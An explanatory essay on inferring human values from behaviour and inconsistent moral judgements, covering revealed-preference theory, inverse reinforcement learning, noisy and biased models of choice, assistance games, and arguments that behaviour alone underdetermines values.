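# Inferring human values from behaviour and inconsistent moral judgements

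## What is being inferred, and from what

Inferring human values means working out what people care about, or what moral principles they hold, from what they do and say. Economists have done this with purchases, psychologists with questionnaires, and moral philosophers with their own verdicts on particular cases. Researchers in artificial intelligence now do it with clicks, ratings and recorded behaviour. They all face the same difficulty, which is that the evidence about one person often supports conflicting conclusions.

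A woman scrolls on her phone until two each night but says she wants to sleep earlier, and there is no special reason to doubt her. Her behaviour suggests that she values the phone more than sleep, while her words suggest the opposite. Her moral judgements can conflict too. On Monday she judges that breaking a promise to a friend was wrong, but on Friday she thinks about the same act again and excuses it. We can't tell from the two judgements alone which one reflects what she really values.

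The bedtime half of the example is common. *Why we postpone sleep* (Suh, 2026) discusses a study by Kok and colleagues in which college students kept sleep diaries and wore motion sensors. The students went to bed later than they had intended on 54% of nights, and 99% of them did so at least once in two weeks. The most common reason was losing track of time (about 33%), followed by wanting some "me" time (20%). Other research has found that some people with insomnia deliberately stay up until they are tired enough to fall asleep. These nights look much alike from the outside, but the student who lost track of time made a mistake, the one who wanted time to herself got it, and the person with insomnia stayed up to make falling asleep easier.

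### The evidence and the things people infer from it

The phone user's behaviour at midnight is a choice. When she says "I'd rather be asleep by eleven", she states a preference. Her verdicts on the broken promise are moral judgements, each about a single case. If she agrees that people should keep their promises, she endorses a principle, which also applies to cases she has never thought about.

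Researchers who study online platforms mostly work with choices and statements. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, define stated preferences as what users say they want and value, and revealed preferences as what their behaviour suggests they want and value. Neither definition distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. They interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that a ratings service scores as unreliable. The study shows that the two measures can differ, but not how common this is, because the researchers screened out people who had no such gap.

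Preferences are worth distinguishing from values. A preference ranks one option above another but carries no information about why. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships. The record of their choices looks the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from other people. A value, on most accounts, includes some of the reason. A person can also have a value without ever acting on it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of valuing not having a scorpion in the bedroom, despite never having found one there.

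De Font-Reaulx uses "value" for a psychological fact about how a person would judge an outcome if she experienced it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses it for facts about what is good or bad and what people should promote. An observer could be entirely right about the phone user's values in de Font-Reaulx's sense without knowing whether they are good.

A moral principle is a general statement, such as "people should keep their promises", that implies verdicts on many cases. An observer can infer a principle from a person's judgements even if that person could not state it, just as a linguist can infer a rule of grammar from the sentences that speakers accept.

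### Policy, reward function, planner

The remaining target of inference is the reward function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes it along with two related concepts.

A policy describes what an agent would do in every situation. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pictures it as a lookup table with an entry for every sequence of observations a person might make. In the phone user's table, the entry for lying in bed at one in the morning with the phone in her hand is to keep scrolling, and the entry for a friend asking how she sleeps is to say that she wants to sleep earlier. The promise on Monday and the promise on Friday have separate entries. The table contains no contradiction, because the entries give actions for different circumstances, and those include the day of the week.

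A reward function represents what the agent wants as a numerical score over situations and actions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, each pairing of a situation with an action gets a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's good sense, biases and errors. In symbols, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy.

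An observer can see only π. Suppose that for the phone user, scrolling at one in the morning scores 0.8, sleeping scores 0.3, and her planner picks the higher score. She scrolls. She also scrolls if the scores are reversed and her planner overrates whatever the next five minutes offer. In the first case, she is doing what she wants, and perhaps made her remark about sleeping earlier out of politeness or because she thought she ought to. In the second, the remark is accurate and the scrolling is a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the ambiguity extends well beyond these two explanations.

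### Predicting her and understanding her

People who talk about "learning human values" may mean any of three tasks. The first is predicting what the phone user will do tonight or say on Friday. The second is describing what she values. The third is deciding what ought to happen, such as whether her phone should lock itself at midnight or whether someone owes the friend an apology.

Christiano's essay is the best short argument that success at predicting a person's behaviour would not be enough to infer her values. Christiano assumes an observer with unlimited computing power and the whole lookup table, so that no prediction about the person can fail. The observer must then find any reasonable representation of roughly what she wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" goal inference problem and considers it still wide open.

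The reason is that models are usually judged by their accuracy, and a perfectly accurate model of the phone user also scrolls until two. To help her do better than she does by herself, a system has to sort the entries in her table into those to keep and those to correct. Accuracy can't be used to sort them, because a correctly predicted mistake counts for as much as a correctly predicted wise decision. Christiano allows that the sorting is manageable in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational and a simple model of error will do. It is harder in tasks such as designing a city or running a company.

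Prediction can still be useful. If the phone user leaves her phone in the kitchen whenever she remembers to, that supports the lapse explanation, but only if we already assume that her plans at nine in the evening reflect her values better than her behaviour in bed at one. Many people would assume this, but the assumption isn't in the table.

### A curve through a few points

This stems from an old problem about induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The line y = x passes through the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). So does the curve y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) for any number c, because the added term is zero at each of the three points. At x = 4 the line gives 4 and the curve gives 4 + 6c, which can be any number, depending on c.

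Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence is not enough to settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a more everyday example. Somebody spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She can't have bought six oranges, but she may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The evidence rules out some combinations but leaves more than one possible.

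Scientists still draw conclusions, largely by preferring simple hypotheses. Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, describes someone heating a sealed pot and plotting pressure against temperature. Infinitely many curves fit the readings perfectly, but scientists will sometimes reject a very bumpy curve that fits perfectly in favour of a smooth one that fits slightly less well. That preference is an extra assumption, and Sober suspects that it may have no single justification that holds everywhere. Simplicity is also hard to measure, because it can depend on the language in which a hypothesis is stated. Following Nelson Goodman, Sober defines "grue" to mean green before the year 2050 and blue after it. In a language that has the word "grue" but lacks "green" and "blue", "all emeralds are grue" is simpler to state than the claim that emeralds stay green.

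The phone user judged the same act differently on the two days, so no principle about the act alone can fit both verdicts. "Breaking a promise to a friend is wrong" doesn't fit Friday's verdict, and a more lenient principle doesn't fit Monday's. The principle that breaking promises is wrong on Mondays and excusable on Fridays does fit both. We would rightly reject it because of a prior conviction about what sort of thing can matter morally, which excludes days of the week. The two verdicts alone give us no reason to reject it.

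More evidence would help with the promise. If she condemned the act on the next twenty occasions, Friday would begin to look like a slip, and experimenters can measure how often people reverse themselves in this way. The scrolling is harder. The encyclopedia distinguishes underdetermination by the evidence at hand from underdetermination by all possible evidence. Two planner-and-reward pairs that produce the same complete policy are an example of the second, at least if behaviour is the only evidence allowed. Background knowledge can narrow the possibilities. In an example of de Font-Reaulx's, a shopper named Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies will favour the misreading. That seems right, but the observer had to learn this from something Ben did or said, and had to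 interpret that too.

### From "is" to "ought"

A perfect description of what a person values would still leave open what ought to be done. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1738), complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. Philosophers now usually make the logical claim that premises can entail a conclusion about what ought to be done only if at least one of them already contains an "ought".

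Gabriel applies this to the study of human behaviour. People can be mistaken in what they do and in what they believe, so a survey of their behaviour or beliefs can't by itself establish how anyone should act. Knowing what is good for a person isn't enough either, since stealing may be in someone's interest without entitling them to steal.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of Hume's problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is a little loose, because what the phone user wants is presumably a fact about her, if a well-hidden one, and no such fact settles whether she ought to want it. Both problems still require a premise that observation alone cannot supply. In the inference of values, that premise is called a normative assumption, and it specifies what counts as a value or a mistake.

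### Why the question matters for machines

For most of its history this was a problem for people trying to understand each other, and a wrong answer did limited damage. The answer matters more when a machine acts on it, as the feed on the phone user's screen already does. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many designers of recommender systems aim to show people the items they are most likely to engage with, presuming these are the items they find most rewarding. By that standard, her scrolling at two in the morning counts as evidence that the feed is serving her well.

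A platform can misjudge what its users want even when it means well. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, while the guest is hoping somebody will take the bowl away. Usage data may not reveal the error. Randomized experiments at Twitter found that people spent more time on the site when it ranked posts by predicted engagement than when it showed the newest first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) points out that this looks like a revealed preference for the ranked version, but that the same users might answer differently in a survey that gives them time to think. More capable systems may not have time to ask, because, as Gabriel observes, a system running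 much faster than people can't wait for instructions at every step and will need some default account of what they want.

AI alignment research has paid little attention to what values are. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither define nor describe values, while 82% use preferences as a substitute for them. These shares are large, even allowing for two limitations of the study. Pairs of readers agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defines value, and the team drew its sample from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training models on human preferences, which must skew the result somewhat.

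There are five main positions on whether the inference can succeed. The most optimistic is that behaviour reveals values, so an observer who watches the phone user for long enough and allows for some random error will learn what she wants. The opposite view is that her behaviour is compatible with any values, and that only a normative assumption can identify hers. Other critics object that choices are not values, because she may scroll from habit or fatigue and care about something else. A more hopeful group proposes to learn moral principles statistically from judgements rather than choices, using so many that slips like hers on Monday or Friday average out. Finally, some philosophers hold that she must revise her judgements before an observer can use them. She would keep the ones she makes with confidence and in good conditions, then adjust these and her principles until they fit together.

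## The case for reading values from behaviour

There are good reasons to start with what the phone user does when inferring what she values. She gives up three hours of sleep night after night to scroll until two, whereas telling a friend that she would like to sleep earlier requires no sacrifice. People also say things to be polite or to look good. And we constantly learn what others want without asking them. Few people would doubt that a man running towards a bus stop wants to catch a bus, or that he wanted a different one if he slows down once he can read the number on the front.

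Defenders of reading values from behaviour accept that people make mistakes, but they argue that mistakes have patterns, and that an observer who knows the patterns can allow for them. In its strongest form, the position is that behaviour reveals values to an observer with a good enough model of human error. Economists first worked out the version that assumes people make no mistakes.

### Shoppers who contradict themselves

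Paul Samuelson made the idea precise in 1938. Economists of the time explained purchases by assuming that consumers maximise utility, a measure of satisfaction that nobody knew how to observe. Samuelson started from the purchases instead. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires her choices to be consistent, so if she ever buys basket x when she could have afforded a different basket y, she never buys y when she could have afforded x.

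Suppose that coffee costs $1 a packet and tea costs $2. A shopper buys one packet of coffee and two of tea, or (1, 2), for $5, when she could have bought (2, 1) for $4. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys (2, 1) for $5 when she could have bought (1, 2) for $4. Her first purchase reveals that she prefers (1, 2), and her second that she prefers (2, 1). She can't be indifferent either, if she likes having more, because each time she could have bought the other basket and spent the spare dollar on something extra. So no stable ranking of baskets explains both purchases.

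The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time, so it can miss longer contradictions, such as a shopper revealing that she prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out every such cycle in which at least one of the rejected baskets was strictly cheaper than the one she bought. Anybody who maximises a utility function that rises with the amount of goods will obey GARP. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite set of purchases contains no such cycle, then some continuous, increasing utility function explains all of them (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). GARP is therefore the only restriction that utility maximisation places on a shopper's purchases.

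The theorem also comes with a test that a computer can run quickly. For each purchase t, look for a utility level u and a positive number λ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − cost of basket t at those prices).

If the numbers exist, a utility function exists. For the coffee and tea buyer, the two conditions are u(2) ≤ u(1) − λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ(1) − λ(2), which is impossible because λ(1) and λ(2) must be positive.

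Suppose a consistent shopper buys (3, 1) when coffee is cheap and (1, 3) when tea is cheap. Each time she spends $5, and the other basket would have cost $7. The conditions become u(2) ≤ u(1) + 2λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) + 2λ(2). With both λs set to 1, the two utility levels can differ by as much as 2 in either direction, so one utility function that fits her purchases ranks (3, 1) above (1, 3) and another does the reverse. She never had to choose between the two baskets, so her purchases don't show which she would take. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes more generally that many utility functions may fit the same finite set of choices.

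The theorem assumes that the shopper likes having more. Without this assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function explains any purchases, because someone who doesn't care what she gets might buy anything. Economists often also assume that utility is concave, which means roughly that each extra packet of coffee adds no more than the one before. But any finite set of purchases that fits an increasing utility function also fits a concave one, so nobody could refute this second assumption from a shopper's receipts.

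Real shoppers do contradict themselves, and Afriat later proposed a way to measure how badly. He treated the shopper as if she had only some fraction of her budget each time, and looked for the largest fraction at which her contradictions disappear. For the coffee and tea buyer it is 0.8, because 80% of $5 is $4, exactly the price of the basket she turned down. Her purchases look like those of a consistent person who wastes up to a fifth of her money. This is already a crude model of error, which measures how far she falls short of consistency but doesn't identify which of her two purchases was the mistake. Amartya Sen and other critics object more fundamentally that even perfectly consistent choices need not show what a person cares about.

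### From purchases to plans

Each purchase in these examples can be understood on its own, but much of what people do only makes sense as part of a sequence, like walking to the kitchen, filling the kettle and waiting. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) extends the economists' idea to sequences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine works out a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In IRL, the machine observes the policy and infers the reward function. Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

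Ng and Russell's setting has a list of states, a list of actions, and a probability of reaching each next state from each state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. A policy is optimal if, in every state, the action it prescribes gives the next state an expected value at least as high as any other action would. Ng and Russell expressed this condition as a set of linear inequalities on the rewards. Every reward function that satisfies them makes the observed behaviour optimal.

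A small example shows how loose the inequalities are. Suppose someone in a flat with a kitchen and a study always walks to the kitchen and stays there. The kitchen gives her a reward of x per minute and the study y. Starting in the kitchen is worth x + γx + γ²x and so on, while starting in the study is worth y + γx + γ²x and so on, since she leaves at once. The two differ by x − y, so her behaviour is optimal whenever x is at least y. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit, as do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0. The last pair is the constant utility function again, which fits any policy in any environment because it makes all behaviour equally good.

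Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy. Their rule of thumb for choosing among the candidates was to prefer the reward function that makes the observed policy better than other policies by the widest margin. If rewards have to lie between −1 and 1, the simplest version of the rule gives the kitchen 1 and the study −1. The rule at least excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but it is the researchers' choice, and the woman's walk to the kitchen doesn't show that she dislikes the study.

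More varied evidence does better than a rule of thumb. If we lock the kitchen and she goes to the café downstairs, she probably wanted coffee, and if she goes to the balcony, she probably wanted company or air. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021, for agents who choose with a certain kind of randomness, that observing agents with the same reward function in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, reduces the ambiguity about what that function is. Their result assumes that the observer knows how the agent plans, while Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns the case where both the reward function and the planner are unknown.

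### Allowing for random error

Early IRL assumed optimal behaviour, which is too much to expect of anybody. Under that assumption one careless step rules out the true reward function for good. Most later work replaces the perfect planner with a noisily rational one, who chooses better options more often and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If v(a) is the value of option a, the probability of choosing it is

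P(a) = exp(βv(a)) / Σ exp(βv(b)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the available options b. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best.

Suppose someone chooses A over B 80 times in 100. The formula makes the odds of choosing A over B equal to exp(β(v(A) − v(B))). The observed odds are 4 to 1, so β(v(A) − v(B)) is ln 4, or about 1.39. A could be better by 1.39 with β equal to 1, or by 0.139 with β equal to 10. Someone with weak preferences who chooses consistently can therefore pick A as often as someone with strong preferences who chooses more randomly, and observing more choices between A and B cannot distinguish them.

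Comparing one difference with another is safer. Suppose she also chooses B over C two times in three, which gives odds of 2 to 1. Since ln 4 is twice ln 2, the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, whatever β is, provided that β stays the same. The noisily rational model then predicts that she will choose A over C with odds of 8 to 1, or about 89% of the time. An observer can check this prediction, so the model is an empirical claim about how people choose as well as a way to account for their lapses. If she chooses A only 60% of the time, the model or the assumption of a constant β is wrong.

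The model also lets an observer learn gradually. Let β be 1, and take two hypotheses, that A is better than B by 1 and that B is better than A by 1. A person picks A with probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. Each choice of A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by e, about 2.7, and three choices multiply them by e³, about 20. After three choices of A, an observer who began undecided is about 95% sure of the first hypothesis, while one who began at 20 to 1 against it is undecided. If the person then picks B, the odds fall by a factor of 2.7, and neither hypothesis is ruled out.

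This is Bayes' rule, which Ramachandran and Amir applied to whole reward functions in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Their method combines prior knowledge with the evidence of behaviour and gives every candidate a probability, instead of picking one by a rule of thumb. The zero reward function is still a candidate, but it is no longer a special problem. A person who cared about nothing would behave at random, so after a few hundred purposeful steps the zero reward function becomes very improbable.

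### How people read each other

Some evidence suggests that people do something similar in their heads. Six-month-old infants already treat simple human movements as aimed at a goal, and expect the person to keep pursuing it efficiently when the surroundings change. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether the Bayesian calculation would predict adults' guesses about goals. They showed 16 participants films of dots moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, and told them the dots were intelligent aliens. The films paused at various points, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

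When a dot in a maze moved around an unbroken wall, people were unsure whether it was heading for goal A or goal B. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went around the wall, they thought B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have taken the shortcut. This inference depends on noticing what the dot did not do and having an idea of what an efficient traveller would have done.

The researchers compared several noisily rational models. A model in which the dot might occasionally change its goal had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, against 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. But a much cruder rule, that the dot wants whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96, so the 0.97 is weak evidence for anything sophisticated. The trials with a gap in the wall are more informative, because participants' ratings there reflected the dot's earlier detour, which the crude rule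 leaves out. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw longer stretches of each path and judged what the dot had wanted at an earlier moment. The correlation with their judgements was 0.95 for the changing-goal model, 0.91 for the crude rule and 0.57 for the fixed-goal model.

These correlations measure how closely a model agrees with human observers. They don't show that either is right about what anyone wants, since a dot in a maze has no wants. They do support the modest claim that ordinary people interpret behaviour by assuming that others act fairly efficiently but make some errors, and that this assumption is precise enough to write down. Most of us would add that our everyday guesses about each other's aims are usually good, since otherwise we would have more trouble coordinating.

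### Building in known biases

Random error does not explain the phone user's behaviour well. If she stayed up late only by random error, she would sometimes go to bed too early. Her errors, if they are errors, all go in the same direction, so anyone who fitted a noisily rational model to her behaviour would conclude that she prefers the phone. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) makes the same point about someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

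They remedy this by building two well-studied failings, false belief and time inconsistency, into the planner. They represent time inconsistency by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps in the future counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and d in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts for $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts for $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

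A naive agent of this kind assumes that her preferences will stay the same, while a sophisticated one predicts her own reversals and plans around them. In the paper's main example, naive Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut store, and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

An example with invented numbers shows why Alice gives in. Suppose the donut is worth 10 when she eats it and −8 one step later, while the café meal is worth 4 on arrival and 4 one step later. Without discounting, the donut is worth 2 in total and the café 8. At the door of the donut store, with the café two steps further on and k = 1, the donut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café 4/3 + 4/4, about 2.3. Ten steps earlier, the donut was worth 10/11 − 8/12, about 0.24, and the café 4/13 + 4/14, about 0.59. So she really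 did prefer the café when she set out, but preferred the donut once she reached the store.

Evans and colleagues infer the agent's tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise level and type (consistent, naive or sophisticated) from its path by computing how probable each combination is. If Alice is naive, she must like the café more than the donut store, because she set out for it, but not so much more that she could walk past the donuts. If a noodle shop on Beth's route happens to be closed, she may have taken her detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The model then divides its probability between the two explanations for her detour, and information about what Beth knew would help to decide between them.

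In another test, an agent chose the donut store on two occasions out of three. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the other choice as noise. A model that included time inconsistency gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. This is a weak conclusion, as it should be with only three observations, but it is the opposite of what counting the choices would suggest. The probability is higher if the researchers assume beforehand that high noise is unlikely, so it depends partly on their assumptions.

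Evans and colleagues compared their model with the judgements of 120 people, who rated possible explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes. The participants gave their highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. They had first seen two other trips that suggested a preference for the café, which must have made temptation an easy guess.

Under this approach, small pieces of the phone user's behaviour are strong evidence of what she values. Leaving her phone in the kitchen at nine is like Beth's longer route, a small inconvenience she accepts to keep herself from scrolling. But the model still treats her impatience as a bias and her undiscounted scores as her preferences. This again favours her plans at nine by assumption, and a person who really does live for the moment would object to it.

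Researchers can keep adding biases to their models of human choice for as long as psychologists keep documenting them. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that any such model will ever be completely accurate, and ask whether a small error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred values.

### Letting the person teach

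So far, the observer has only watched. The people we know well are easier to read partly because they help us, by explaining themselves and by exaggerating a gesture when we look puzzled. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this help as a game between a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these probabilities as it sees what the human does. Researchers now usually call this set-up an assistance game.

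In plain IRL, a robot that watches people in the morning will learn that coffee is rewarding, and if it simply adopts the reward function it has inferred, it will try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot shares the human's reward, so it tries to get coffee for the human. Because the robot is uncertain how the human likes their coffee, it also has a reason to ask, and the human has a reason to show it where the spare beans are. The designers don't have to program teaching or learning as separate aims, since both help to increase the shared reward.

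Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a human who acts as though the robot weren't there does not, in general, play the game well. One of their examples shows why. A human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She first makes two items in any mixture, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.53, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and that the robot initially treats every θ as equally likely. If she considers only her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.06. The robot concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, averages this to 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 47.7 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only 1. But the robot would expect an even mixture only from someone with no preference, so it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. She therefore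 loses 0.06 on her own work and gains 2.3 from the robot's.

Her demonstration is therefore a good record of her preferences only if we read it as a message rather than as an ordinary choice. The same thing happened in a test where a robot learned to move about a grid in which some squares gave more reward than others. When an efficient expert walked to the best spot, the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. When a demonstrator instead chose a path to teach the robot, passing through several good areas, it learned more about where the rewards were.

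For a long time researchers could solve only small versions of assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier examples as having around ten or fewer reward parameters and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. It uses an environment with about 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for the human and the assistant to learn over repeated rounds. In the long run, they get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would get. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe are hard.

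The main weakness here is that the human in the game knows her own reward function, which the phone user may not. If she is unsure whether she would be happier scrolling less, she has no definite preference to teach, and a machine that treats her behaviour as a lesson will learn her confusion along with her values.

### From one value to the next

Behaviour also reveals what people value in too few situations. People care about catastrophes that haven't happened and technologies that don't exist yet, but, as with the scorpion in the bedroom, they have never had a chance to act on those concerns. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem, and argues that it becomes more serious as machines become more powerful, because a machine that can affect more outcomes needs to know what people think of more outcomes. Statistics can help in some domains. Spotify, for example, can predict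 whether someone will like an unfamiliar band from what similar listeners enjoy, but this method doesn't work for unprecedented events because nobody has yet responded to them.

He proposes inferring values from other values, which we do easily. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin wouldn't want the scorpion either, since the cousin presumably values health. Many of our values are instrumental, meaning we hold them because of what they lead to. An observer who knows someone's basic values and beliefs about cause and effect can work out many of their other values.

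The value of an outcome is its intrinsic value, meaning what it is worth for its own sake, plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other things. Suppose, for illustration, that Miriam is considering a flu vaccination, and that having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it 0. If she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, her expected loss falls from 30 to 10, so being vaccinated is worth 20 to her. If the injection is unpleasant and has an intrinsic value of −2, the total is 18. If she believes she is immune anyway, the vaccine doesn't change her expected loss, so being vaccinated is worth −2 to her.

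The inference also works in reverse. An observer who sees Miriam getting the injection can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu. De Font-Reaulx objects that standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would stop at the first step and record only that vaccination is rewarding to Miriam. This misdescribes her, because a utility function, like any ranking, leaves out why she wants to be vaccinated. A machine relying only on that record might offer her more injections.

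This improves on treating each value as a separate fact to be read off from behaviour. Its weak point is working back from an action to the reason for it. Miriam may have had the injection because her employer requires it, or to reassure her mother, and an observer would already have to know a good deal about her to say which. The paper argues from examples and from findings in neuroscience that people compute expected values, but doesn't test the method on anyone. It also leaves open what a machine should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of De Font-Reaulx's smoker, who values smoking only because he thinks it harmless. The method would show how his desire depends on the mistake, which a bare ranking could not, but somebody would still have to decide whether to give him cigarettes.

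### Several values and how people weigh them

People who hold the same values can still disagree about what to do because they weight those values differently. A single reward function combines the values and their weights. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) separate the two and learn them in two stages.

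The first stage learns what each value means in a particular setting. The researchers take a list of values as given and train a neural network to learn a reward function for each one from comparisons between pairs of action sequences. Each comparison includes a number for how much better one sequence does on that value. The whole community is supposed to share these reward functions. The second stage learns how much weight one person gives each value. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm takes that person's behaviour and searches for the weights under which a noisily rational agent would visit the same situations and take the same actions as often as that person does.

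The paper illustrates value weights with a choice between two routes across a city. The route through the centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the centre totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so she takes the highway. The highway is slower, so an observer who saw only this trip might easily think she cared more about fuel than time.

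The researchers tested the method on two simulated domains. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise can face any of 1,200 situations and chooses among seven actions, such as evacuating people, containing the fire or preparing equipment. Its two values are professionalism, which favours good practice and caution, and proximity, which favours saving lives at almost any risk. In Roadworld, agents drive through a network of 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

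Using the meanings learned in the first stage instead of the true ones, the system ranked pairs of action sequences correctly more than 98% of the time in Firefighters and every time in Roadworld. In Firefighters, the second stage recovered each agent's weights almost exactly, with errors of at most about 0.002, and the combined system ranked more than 99% of new pairs as the agent would have.

Roadworld was harder. The learned weights reproduced the agents' route choices, but some were far from the true weights, as these cases from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show. Weights are listed in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

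| True weights | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The agent in the last row doesn't care about sustainability, but the system gave sustainability a weight of about 0.15 because fast roads also save fuel, so drivers who want to save time mostly choose the same streets as drivers who want to save fuel. The error does little harm as long as the two values favour the same roads. If the city built a fast road that wasted fuel, the system would wrongly predict that this agent would hesitate to use it. Data from a city with such a road would probably have corrected the weights, which is the same lesson as in the locked kitchen example.

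These results are good, but the test was easy. The researchers built the agents to act only on the listed values, except when breaking ties, and the agents' weights really did combine by simple addition. In Firefighters the agents also made their choices by the same noisy procedure that the learning algorithm assumes. In both domains the algorithm had the agents' complete policies, whereas an observer of real people would have only a sample of their behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and add that people in a multicultural society may not agree on what a value like fairness means. They have tried a related method on real data about one-off decisions, but not yet on data about sequences of choices, such as a person's decisions to keep using their phone over several hours.

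## The argument that behaviour fits any values

Researchers gave each method in the previous section a model of how people turn their values into actions, whether perfect choice, random error or a list of known biases. Critics argue that they had to, because behaviour is compatible with any values until someone assumes something about how people choose. Christiano argued this informally, and Armstrong and Mindermann turned part of the argument into theorems.

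### Why perfect imitation is not enough

In Christiano's easy goal inference problem, the observer already has the full table of what a person would do. The observer could use it to copy a good surgeon exactly, which would be useful, but the copy would include her mistakes, and the table doesn't show which of her actions are mistakes.

That information has to come from a model of the person's mistakes. Suppose a chess player often sacrifices her queen for no clear gain. A machine that treats the sacrifices as errors will play in her style without them, while one that treats them as something she enjoys will look for more chances to make them. Both models predict her games equally well, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

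Christiano doubts that anyone can easily write such a model down. Human decisions come from a complex mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so the most principled answer to "what is the brain optimising?" may be reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue on their behalf. He expects describing how people fall short of their goals to be about as hard as describing their behaviour completely. Progress in cognitive science might help, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

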